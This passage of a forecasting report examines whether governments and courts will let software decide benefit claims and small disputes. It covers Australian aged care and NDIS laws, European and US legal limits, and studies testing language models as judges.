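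The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of automated aged care assessments in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) backed it. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, in its report of 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two of the royal commission's recommendations. The department cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The investigation didn't test whether the results were clinically correct, so the error rate is still unknown.

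The Ombudsman in Robodebt's time had moved just as fast, but his report reassured ministers.

So far the tool has stayed in use. The Senate passed a bill to restore the human override, but as of July the lower house had not passed it. The government plans a narrower review route for exceptional cases from January 2027 and an independent review in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law in late November.

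### Software that exercises discretion

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for disabled Australians. A 2026 bill lets computers make "evaluative determinations" in the scheme, which iTnews explains as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Robodebt automated calculations, and did them badly, but these decisions normally need a person to weigh the evidence.

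Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher analysed the bill for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). They wrote that it would let software decide a person's support needs and funding, although the government had spoken of automating "low-value, routine claims". The bill also removed the usual internal review of automated decisions by a more senior officer. The agency's chief executive could step in instead, but Santow and Sacher expected that to be rare.

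SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) traces the bill's cuts to the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. One of the warning signs in Robodebt was that the government had already counted the savings, though this forecast isn't for the automation alone. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that the Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting. It became law two days later. Weisenberger still described it as giving decision-making powers to a computer program, so any amendments apparently left the automation in place. In late August, the changes that NDIS (2026) listed as already in effect concerned plan reassessments and pricing.

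This is the strongest evidence so far that the agency question could resolve "yes". But the NDIS funds support instead of paying an income, so the question's wording should make clear whether such funding counts as a disability benefit.

### Three years without a framework

By September 2026 the government had not set up the legal framework or the monitoring body that the royal commission recommended, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. It consulted on a framework in 2024 and early 2025, gave the Attorney-General the job again in July 2026, and was still consulting in September. Permission to automate disability decisions became law about three months after the budget, whereas the general safeguards are still not in place after more than three years.

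Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September to supply them. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists disclosure of where agencies automate, a human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which records no vote on the bill, it would also bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. This ban would run counter to the NDIS law passed three weeks earlier.

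The bill would also create a public register, which would give forecasters the denominator they lack for one country. However, the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own framework, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The bill probably has less than a 5% chance of passing in this form, but the government could adopt parts of it.

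### Dutch risk scoring after the scandal

The Dutch student finance agency used a risk profile to choose which students to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from home. It kept using the profile until 2023, more than two years after the parliamentary report on childcare benefits. The government later decided to repay a total of about €61 million to more than 10,000 students. A court ruled against SyRI in 2020, but a law that took effect in 2025 lets public bodies share and analyse data to find fraud and crime. Critics call it "Super SyRI".

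These systems picked people for checks and left the decision to officials, so they are weak evidence about fully automated decisions. But they suggest that a scandal in one Dutch agency didn't stop others from doing similar work.

### Did the scandals change the direction?

A scandal may end one scheme without stopping the spread of automated decisions, and the Australian record mostly fits this reading. Six years after Robodebt ended, another department let software make the final decision on care for old people, and Parliament then allowed software to make discretionary decisions about disabled people.

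The other reading, that scandals steer governments towards safer automation, fits Sweden and Michigan better than Australia. Sweden replaced a risk model with employers' records, and Michigan gave fraud findings back to its staff. Services Australia has been cautious too. iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reports that the agency's machine learning for fraud and debt was a "long, long way" from ready for use. But Australia as a whole started with frailty and disability, which are not simple, well-recorded facts.

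The Australian government now gets legal authority before it automates. Robodebt collapsed because no law supported income averaging, whereas the aged care tool and the NDIS changes both have a basis in legislation. Legislation makes automation lawful and harder for a court to stop, but it doesn't make it accurate. Of the 31 systems that Redden and colleagues found withdrawn after use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. For a high-stakes scheme with an authorising statute, I would lower the withdrawal rate from 3% to about 2% a year, or 8% over four years.

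Governments may also repair such schemes instead of withdrawing them. If the Australian parliament restores the assessors' override and requires them to approve each result, the aged care tool will stay in use but will draft decisions instead of making them. Forecasters who ask only whether the tool is still in use would miss that change.

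## Find out what the law lets a machine decide

Australia's aged care tool can override a human assessor because a statute allows it. French law would probably forbid the same tool because it bases decisions on health data. Legal rules on automated decisions can be bars, permissions or conditions. A bar requires a person to make the decision. A permission, usually an authorising statute, lets a computer make it. A condition adds duties, such as notice, reasons or human review. A parliament can grant a permission in a few months, but a constitutional bar will probably still be in force in 2030.

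### Bars

Article 92 of Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges. If a tenant in Cologne sues for a €900 deposit and the landlord replies that the tenant ruined the carpet, a judge has to decide. If the tenant instead applies for a payment order and the landlord ignores it, no judge has to consider the claim, because nobody is ruling on whether he owes the money. German law has let machines process payment orders since 1977 without breaching Article 92.

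An April 2026 paper on AI in the courts by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts puts Article 92 of the Basic Law first among the constitutional limits, treats the courts' core work as something only people can do, and rejects AI as a way to cut staff (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). Amending the Basic Law requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament. The chance that Germany removes the Article 92 bar by the end of 2030 is below 1%.

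Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds 27 of the OECD's 38 members. It guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal" to anyone whose civil rights are in dispute or who faces a criminal charge. The article doesn't mention humans, and the European Court of Human Rights is not known to have ruled on whether a machine could be a tribunal.

Two of its judgments from 1984 explain why Article 6 restricts courts more than agencies. In *Öztürk v. Germany*, the court held that a small fine for careless driving was a criminal charge, but that an administrative authority could impose it if the driver could then go to a proper tribunal. An automated fine or benefit decision can meet that test if a court can rehear the case. But in *De Cubber v. Belgium*, the court held that ordinary courts must satisfy Article 6 from the first hearing. A machine judgment with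 an appeal to a human judge, as in the Estonian headlines, would therefore probably breach Article 6 unless the machine counted as a tribunal. A 2020 ruling against Iceland, which described a tribunal as made up of judges chosen on merit, makes that harder to argue.

People can waive some of these rights, as they do when they agree to arbitration, so a small claims scheme that both sides choose might be lawful. The other 11 OECD members, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, are not parties to the convention, though their constitutions also protect the right to a court.

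Ordinary statutes can also bar automated decisions. Since 2018 French law has forbidden agencies to decide an administrative appeal by computer alone. A driver who disputes a French parking charge must first appeal to the town or its contractor, so the rule applies. A French town therefore could not lawfully send the 1,000 automated rejections that would settle the fines question.

### Permissions

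Agencies need legal permission to automate decisions partly because a court may otherwise find that nobody made them. In 2018 an Australian court considered a tax office letter that seemed to waive part of the interest on a man's debt. Software had produced the letter from details an official entered. A majority of the court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

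Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating the computer's decision as an official's. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 federal Acts with such clauses, most of which passed with little or no debate. Section 6A of the social security administration law, which came from a 2001 bill on debt recovery, is typical. It lets the head of the department use computer programs for any decision under the law, and the result is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

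This clause did not make Robodebt lawful, because it gave the computer only the Secretary's powers, and the Secretary had no power to raise a debt from averaged income alone. To judge whether a scheme is lawful, a forecaster has to check both whether a computer may make the decision and whether the law allows anyone to make it that way.

Germany's section 35a, in force since January 2017, is much narrower. An agency can issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it, as one does for online car registration, and the agency has no discretion or margin of judgement. Tax offices and social security agencies have their own, looser rules, which let software decide unless something about the case needs an official. Social security agencies must also take account of relevant facts that a person supplies and the software would miss.

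Under Finland's law, which took effect in May 2023, an agency can automate a case only if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. People must write the rules the software applies, which excludes machine-learning models that work out their own. Anyone who doesn't get what they asked for must be able to request a free review by a person.

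Finland's justice ministry is already studying the legal conditions for using AI at every stage of a case, including the final decision (Meritähti, 2026). In March, Meritähti, a ministry official, asked Estonia about its bill on automated decisions, which would go further than Finland's current law because it covers discretionary decisions.

The United Kingdom has let computers make benefit decisions since 1998, as long as an official is responsible for the computer. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations could make significant decisions about people by software alone only in a few listed cases. Now they generally can, if they tell the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restriction remains for sensitive data such as health records, so it still covers disability claims. The Act defines a fully automated decision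 as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can make regulations on what that means, so the legal boundary could move without a new Act of Parliament.

### Why discretion is the usual dividing line

An official has discretion when the law allows more than one outcome. A town that must charge €40 for parking without a ticket has no discretion over the amount, but if it may cancel the charge in exceptional circumstances, someone has to decide whether a sick child qualifies. Administrative law in many countries requires the official to consider the particular case and treats applying a fixed rule to everyone as a misuse of discretion. Rule-based software can only apply fixed rules, so this requirement comes close to banning its use for discretionary decisions.

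| Law | Needs a further law for each use? | Covers discretionary decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Yes | No |
| Finland, 2023 | No | Only if an official has assessed the part that needs judgement |
| Sweden, 2018 | No | Does not exclude them |
| Estonia, proposed | No | Yes |
| Australia, section 6A | No | Yes |

Jobberns and Guihot note that an Australian government advisory council gave the same advice in 2004, recommending that computers make final decisions only where there is no discretion. Parliament nevertheless went on passing broad clauses in 2009 and 2012, and in August 2026 it allowed software to make discretionary decisions in disability insurance.

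Agencies often avoid automating discretionary decisions even where the statute allows it. Sweden's general clause does not exclude such decisions, but its agencies have mostly automated cases that can be decided from register data.

Whether a decision involves legal discretion does not exactly match how hard it is to automate. In German law, deciding whether a person is too ill to work involves no discretion, because there is legally one right answer and a court can check it in full, but the decision is still very hard to automate with written rules. For discretionary decisions, a large language model can read a driver's explanation about a sick child, which weakens the argument that software cannot consider individual circumstances. The remaining objection is that a person should be responsible for the choice.

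### Conditions in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when a statute authorises them and protects the person's rights, or when the person explicitly consents. Public agencies mostly rely on a statute. If the decision uses health data, the person must consent or the law must serve a substantial public interest, with safeguards. Because the agency question concerns disability claims, this health data condition is the main European legal obstacle to a "yes".

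The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Government agencies therefore cannot escape Article 22 by having an official approve whatever a risk score suggests. A case can count as decided by a human under the formal test in the forecast questions but as automated under EU law.

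The ruling also called broad permissions into question. Enqvist (2024), in *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, concludes that a general clause such as Sweden's is not enough unless the clause, or the other laws around it, makes clear what data the agency will process and how it will protect people. Parliaments need not pass a new law for each system, though, and an older benefits statute may be specific enough. Estonia's bill faces the same difficulty. If the Court of Justice rejected a general clause, it could put many existing schemes in doubt at once.

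A change to Article 22 is pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. A Council draft appeared to drop that rewording, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the right but eased the contract exception. According to an earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), this means a company could automate a decision even if a member of staff could have made it. The exception for decisions authorised by statute would barely change, so the reform matters more to lenders and marketplaces than to benefits agencies.

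National governments settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Final negotiations have to wait for the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), whose members had tabled 1,840 amendments by mid-November (Alexandersson, *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler*, 2026). EU leaders wanted a deal by the end of 2026 and will almost certainly miss that date.

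### The AI Act's timetable

Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions, and the EU AI Act adds rules for AI systems. The Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, cut or reclaim them. AI that helps a court research the facts and law or apply the law to a case is also high-risk, as are similar tools in alternative dispute resolution. Tools that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work can be exempt from the high-risk classification. The Act's high-risk list does not include ordinary parking and traffic fines.

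The Act permits high-risk systems under certain conditions. Suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public authorities must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights and register their use. The Act's introductory text adds that humans must make the final decisions in courts, but that text isn't binding by itself.

Software that only applies rules written by people is outside the Act, so the two laws cover different systems.

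| | Software decides alone | Software advises an official |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Article 22 | Usually neither |
| Machine-learning or language model | Article 22 and the AI Act | The AI Act, and Article 22 if the official relies heavily on it |

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that on 7 May EU negotiators provisionally agreed to amend the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The amendment moved the duties for benefits and court systems to 2 December 2027. As passed in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. An agency that wants to postpone the duties therefore has a reason to launch its system before December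 2027.

### Conditions in the United States and Australia

The United States has no general statute like Article 22. Its constitution forbids the government to take away a person's property, including benefits they already receive, without due process. In the leading case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability payments before giving him a hearing, because he could have one afterwards. To decide what process is due, courts weigh the importance of the benefit to the person, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost of those safeguards to the government.

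Under this test, a system's accuracy affects whether it is legal. In 2016 a federal court in Idaho ruled that a formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed claims over Michigan's automated fraud findings to proceed. So American agencies can often automate without new permission, but courts may later strike down the result.

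Australia will soon require organisations covered by its privacy law to explain in their privacy policies which important decisions about people a computer makes or strongly influences, and what personal information it uses. The requirement starts on 10 December 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Of the 23 agencies in the regulator's earlier website check, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it at all. The new policies should show which agencies automate decisions, but the law does not require them to publish how many.

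### From statute to large-scale use

The delay between a law and its use determines which permissions can still affect a forecast to the end of 2030. The table gives seven cases with known dates. The delays are approximate because "large-scale" is a loose label.

| Law | Date | Large-scale use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish general clause | In force July 2018 | Already common | None |
| Finnish general clause | In force May 2023 | Already common | None |
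| German income tax | In force January 2017 | 11% of Berlin returns in 2018 | 1 year |
| Australian aged care | Passed November 2024 | Mandatory from November 2025 | 1 year |
| French speed cameras | Passed June 2003 | Several million notices by 2006 | 3 years |
| German payment orders | In force July 1977 | First automated court in 1982, all states by 2007 | 5 years to the first court |
| Australian social security | Bill of 2001 | Robodebt in 2015 | 14 years |

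The first four laws covered software that agencies were already using in some form. Finland passed its law after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2019 for automating without a proper legal basis. Berlin processed 4.4% of tax returns automatically in 2016, before the German law took effect. The lack of a statute is therefore only weak evidence that an agency isn't automating.

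In the last three cases, governments had to build the system, and the delay ranged from three to 14 years. The Australian figure needs care because the 2001 clause had a simpler use from the start. The government's explanatory note described a program that would deduct existing debts from people's payments. Governments only used the clause for the harder task of calculating new debts much later, when one wanted the savings.

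All four laws with existing software led to large-scale use within four years, compared with one of the three without it. Adding one to the successes and two to the cases, as before, gives estimates of 83% and 40%. Both are probably too high because the table leaves out laws that agencies never used, possibly including some of Australia's 35 clauses. Reasonable working estimates are 70% where the software already runs with human approval and 30% where an agency has to build it.

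A law passed at the end of 2028 could therefore still have an effect by the end of 2030 if agencies already use the software to draft decisions. A government starting from nothing would probably have needed its law by 2026. Australia passed its disability insurance law in August 2026, a little over four years before the end of 2030.

Courts may take longer than agencies. Germany needed five years to automate payment orders in one court and another 25 to extend this to every state. England has had a law on online court rules since 2022 but hasn't issued any rules under it. Latvia's law on undisputed debts took effect in July 2026, and the country's court statistics for 2027 should provide a more recent figure for the delay in courts.

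## Test whether current models can decide these cases

Automated adjudication needs capable software as well as legal permission. Recent language models apply clear legal rules to agreed facts more reliably than the judges who took the same tests. Researchers have tested them much less on working out what happened, which takes most of the effort in a small claim. Limited capability is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of automated judgments in simple disputes over documents, but a stronger one for disability claims.

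### Following the law when the facts are settled

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted a general who supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether his conviction should stand. Half of the judges received a precedent that supported upholding it, and half received one that supported overturning it. The experimenters also varied whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, which should make no legal difference.

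Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions. It tended to follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character, while the judges tended to do the opposite. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, the model upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so about 40% of the time. The 40% figure is rough because only about eight judges had each version. Three of the 31 judges, who had only an hour, wrote reasons that contradicted their own ruling, while none of the model's 100 answers did.

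GPT-4o could read only summaries of the longest documents. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, could read them in full, and its decisions were further from the judges' than GPT-4o's. Of 14 reruns with other models or settings, 12 produced decisions closer to those of a group of law students than to the judges'.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary court work. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a case about a woman injured in her friend's car. The court had put her pain and suffering at $750,000, and the question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, or of Nebraska, which has no cap. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes each and chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in every run. Only older models without built-in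 step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, and the difference was slight.

Some of the judges had to apply a flexible standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. An unexpected answer under that standard may be a legitimate use of discretion, so the 52% is not an error rate for American courts.

Models can also be too rigid. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. This rigidity is a bigger drawback when a parking officer has discretion to excuse a driver with a sick child than when a claim depends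 on a deadline.

The models in that study gave much more consistent answers than people did, but different models can consistently give opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five models whether to break a contract for a better deal when the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The models were advising one party rather than ruling on a dispute, but the results suggest that a court could change its decisions by changing its AI supplier.

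### Failing the Polish exam

Writing a full judgment is harder than choosing between two outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The official jury marked their answers. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from a case description and need 50 out of 100 points to pass. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8.

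The three models averaged about 19 of the 90 points for substance, or 21%, although the paper's conclusion describes average substantive accuracy only as below 40%. All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions, even though their software could search statutes and past rulings while the human candidates worked from memory. The jury found citations of nonexistent articles and complained that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that was not in the case. However, the marks mostly reflect the quality of the reasoning, and the jury considered the outcome Claude reached largely correct.

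GPT-4.1 did much better at routine checks, extracting details such as filing dates and fees from 101 of the chamber's cases with about 98% accuracy. A rule-based system needs this kind of data, and so do the Swedish tax officials who still read taxpayers' notes.

Both leading models in the exam date from spring 2025. GPT-4.1 also lacks built-in reasoning, as did the models that performed worst in the car accident experiment. A model from late 2026 would probably score higher, but the car accident results don't show by how much, because models in that experiment had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska, not write a ten-page judgment.

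### Better arguments win more often

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how well models can listen to argument, as a good judge does, without simply rewarding the better lawyer. The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty other set-ups, from small open models to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then acted as the judge in about 1,200 trials each.

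The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. Their measure of persuadability is the distance from half:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the 20 judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. When the largest commercial models judged, the stronger advocate won 60% to 63% of the time on average, and 66% to 79% in the most lopsided pairing.

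Swapping the order of the two arguments changed the result in 11% to 18% of trials for these larger models and in 58% for the worst small model. Some of these changes are ordinary randomness. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its result in 11% of trials, but it also departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs with no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% to 5% of such runs but changed its result in 16% to 18% of trials after the swap, so the order probably affected it.

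When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an argument against the answer it had given earlier, it switched sides 11% to 18% of the time. When the prompt also included its own earlier decision, it switched 55% to 66% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in no more than 11% of those trials. The choice of model therefore matters for appeals and for any scheme that lets the losing side comment on a draft, because with some models the losing side would benefit from objecting.

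No human judges took part, so the experiment can't show whether models are easier to sway than people. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, so it is often unclear which argument is stronger. Split appeals also leave more room for persuasion than most small claims do. But a debt collector with a good template and a defendant typing on a phone may differ more in how persuasively they argue than any two of the models that wrote the arguments.

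### Predicting real disputes

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) used real disputes that are closer in kind to small claims. It covered 104 car insurance cases from India's national consumer commission and 351 domain name cases, in which a trademark owner demands a web address that somebody else has registered. The researchers started with the 3,681 domain name cases that the World Intellectual Property Organization decided in English in 2021, and dropped about nine in ten because the registrant had not formally replied.

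The best set-ups named the winner in 80% of the insurance cases and 73% of the domain cases. Always naming the usual winner, the insured driver or the trademark owner, would have been right in 66% and 67%. The gains of 14 and 6 points are probably overestimates, because they come from the best of 12 combinations of models and instructions. The models also favoured the trademark owner, and the most balanced set-up identified only 31% of the cases that the domain's registrant had won. A court that used such a system would mostly rule for the usual winner, which would harm defendants with a good case.

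These models were small (the best known was GPT-4o-mini), and current ones would probably do better. A fair rerun would need new disputes, because the old decisions are public and newer models may have learned them in training.

### Finding the facts

In all five tests, somebody else had already put the facts in order.

| Test | Newest models tested | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | Gemini 3 Pro | Agreed statement and trial judgment |
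| Car accident | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | An earlier judge's findings |
| Polish exam | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet | Exam paper |
| Split appeals | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Summaries of published judgments |
| Insurance and domain names | GPT-4o-mini | Summaries of published decisions |

Judges tend to set out the facts that support their conclusion, so a model that reads a summary of the decision gets some help. The *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) draws on real labour and social security judgments but has the same limitation, because one of its tasks gives the model the court's own findings and asks what compensation was at stake.

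*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which studies unemployment insurance, criticises earlier tests for checking whether a model reaches the right conclusion from complete information but not whether it recognises that information is missing. Language models write equally confident answers whether or not they have all the information. According to the paper, unemployment systems broke down when claims surged in the pandemic mainly because establishing the facts took too long.

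Another difficulty is that people without lawyers describe their cases in their own words, and the wording may affect a model's answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports this kind of effect. It used 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits to measure whether a model's answer depended on who the user seemed to be.

Tests on real small claims files, including the parties' photographs and messages, are hard to find. For disability benefits, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compares models with professionals who assess people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The hardest question is whether someone needs constant or long-term care because they can't live independently. Unlike the car accident, this question has no rule that leads from a few facts to one result. The researchers wanted to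 know whether models would decide more consistently than people, but the models reproduced human inconsistency.

### The €900 deposit

Suppose the tenant in Cologne sends the court her lease, proof that she paid the €900 deposit and the message arranging to return the keys. The landlord sends a photograph of a stained carpet and an invoice for a new one at €1,200. Suppose also that the law makes the landlord prove the damage and lets him charge only for the carpet's remaining value. The carpet was seven years into an expected life of ten, so its remaining value is 30% of €1,200, or €360. The tenant should get back €540 if she stained it and all €900 if she didn't.

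A current model can do nearly all of this. It can confirm from the documents that the tenant paid the deposit and moved out, find the rule, and calculate both results. It can't tell from the file whether the stain was there when she moved in. The photograph has no date, nobody wrote a move-in report, and she says the previous tenant spilled the paint.

From these documents alone, the model could apply the burden of proof and award the tenant €900. That would be defensible but premature. A judge would first ask the landlord for the original image file and ask the tenant whether she had ever complained about the stain. Software could ask the same questions in writing if its developers had designed it to do so before deciding.

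Both parties might leave out the carpet's age because they don't know that it matters. A model that deducted the full invoice would then leave the tenant with nothing.

The landlord could also alter the invoice to €2,400, which would raise his share to €720 and cut hers to €180. Image and text generators have made such forgeries easy. Software can check that the figures on an invoice add up, but only the shop can confirm that it issued the invoice. A judge with 20 minutes for the case probably won't ring the shop either, though the prospect of being questioned in person may deter some landlords.

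If both sides answer every question and still contradict each other, somebody has to decide whom to believe. There is poor evidence for the common claim that human judges are especially skilled at this. A 2006 review of 206 studies by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time. A dated move-in report would do more to help either a human or an automated judge decide accurately, and a country that made such reports compulsory could automate more deposit cases without better software.

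### Would people accept the result?

Experiments on public acceptance mostly ask people to imagine a case. The marketing researcher Gizem Yalcin and colleagues ran two such experiments with a total of 1,822 participants. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complicated cases, which fits Briggs's guess that taxpayers would let a robot decide a case about a kettle but not one about a child.

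The law professors Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia also found, in two experiments, that people considered human judges fairer than machine judges. The gap shrank, and perhaps closed, when the machine gave the parties a hearing and an understandable decision. Doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness contributed more to the gap than a feeling that it had not let people speak. If that is right, published accuracy tests on real cases could change opinions.

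Both teams published before ChatGPT appeared, so their participants had little experience of software that answers in full sentences. People's answers about an imagined court may also be a poor guide to what they do. Buyers on eBay accepted decisions by software when the software was quick and the sum was small.

### Do reviewers defer to the draft?

If people insist on a human judge, much depends on how carefully that judge reads what the software wrote. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's exam paper looked almost like a professional's work and that even the jury at first thought the models' judgments were sound. The jurors noticed the faults when they read closely, but they were examiners with a marking scheme and only three papers to read. A judge with 60 cases a month may read less closely.

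Using a second model, GPT-4o, as the checker did not help. It gave the same three papers 88, 90 and 85 points, so it missed both the legal errors and the large difference in quality between them. *Judge AI* and its successor suggest that newer models follow rules better, but neither tested them as graders.

Fluent answers can also be good. In a Stanford experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), 16 American law professors rated answers to contract law questions without knowing who had written them, and gave the AI's answers higher marks than their colleagues'. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) warns against relying on such impressions, because a model can produce persuasive legal prose without the reasoning that should support it. The professors and the Polish jury judged different tasks, but the contrast is a reason to trust detailed marking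 over first impressions.

In controlled experiments, people have deferred to algorithms less than critics expect. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose whether a Wisconsin judge saw a computer-generated risk score in about 1,900 arrest cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

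These experiments probably understate how far people would defer to a drafted judgment, because they tested scores. Rejecting a score doesn't add to the judge's writing, but a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new one. Deference is also more likely with the AI Arbitrator than in Shenzhen, where the judge decides first.

### Judgement and human error

Posner does not conclude from his experiments that machines should replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that when a case is close enough to be a coin toss, he would rather a person tossed the coin, so that others could dispute the result. Law students also apply rules rigidly, he pointed out, and nobody wants them as judges. Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision but not always the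 real ones, and the reasons a model offers may not be what produced its answer. Courts also belong to a system of appeals and public pressure that would be hard to copy in software.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges in principle, arguing that even a model that always predicted what a good judge would decide would be relying on correlations between patterns in legal texts. If that argument is sound, making models more accurate would not overcome the objection.

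People who decide thousands of cases also make many errors. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that staff had worked on were wrong. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that the chance of approval for a typical disability claim could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it.

The car accident experiment also weakens the argument that judges depart from the rules for good reasons. If the 61 judges had been bending the law out of compassion, they should have favoured the more sympathetic party, but they did not, and their rulings looked close to random. Sympathy did sway the judges in the war crimes case, so compassion explains some departures from the law but not all.

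The two positions differ less on small cases than on large ones. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran themselves imagine software deciding low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. The deposit case shows that such a dispute can quickly come to require more than that.

A court could test a model on 1,000 small claims that its judges have already decided. It would give the original files to the model and to a second judge, then compare their decisions with the first judge's. If the second judge agreed with the first in 80% of cases, a model that agreed in 78% would be about as predictable as a colleague, while one that agreed in 60% would not be ready. Los Angeles is already trying its drafting tool on motions that judges have decided, but without a second judge it will be hard to tell the tool's mistakes from the judge's.

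## Choose leading indicators and the signals of rapid expansion

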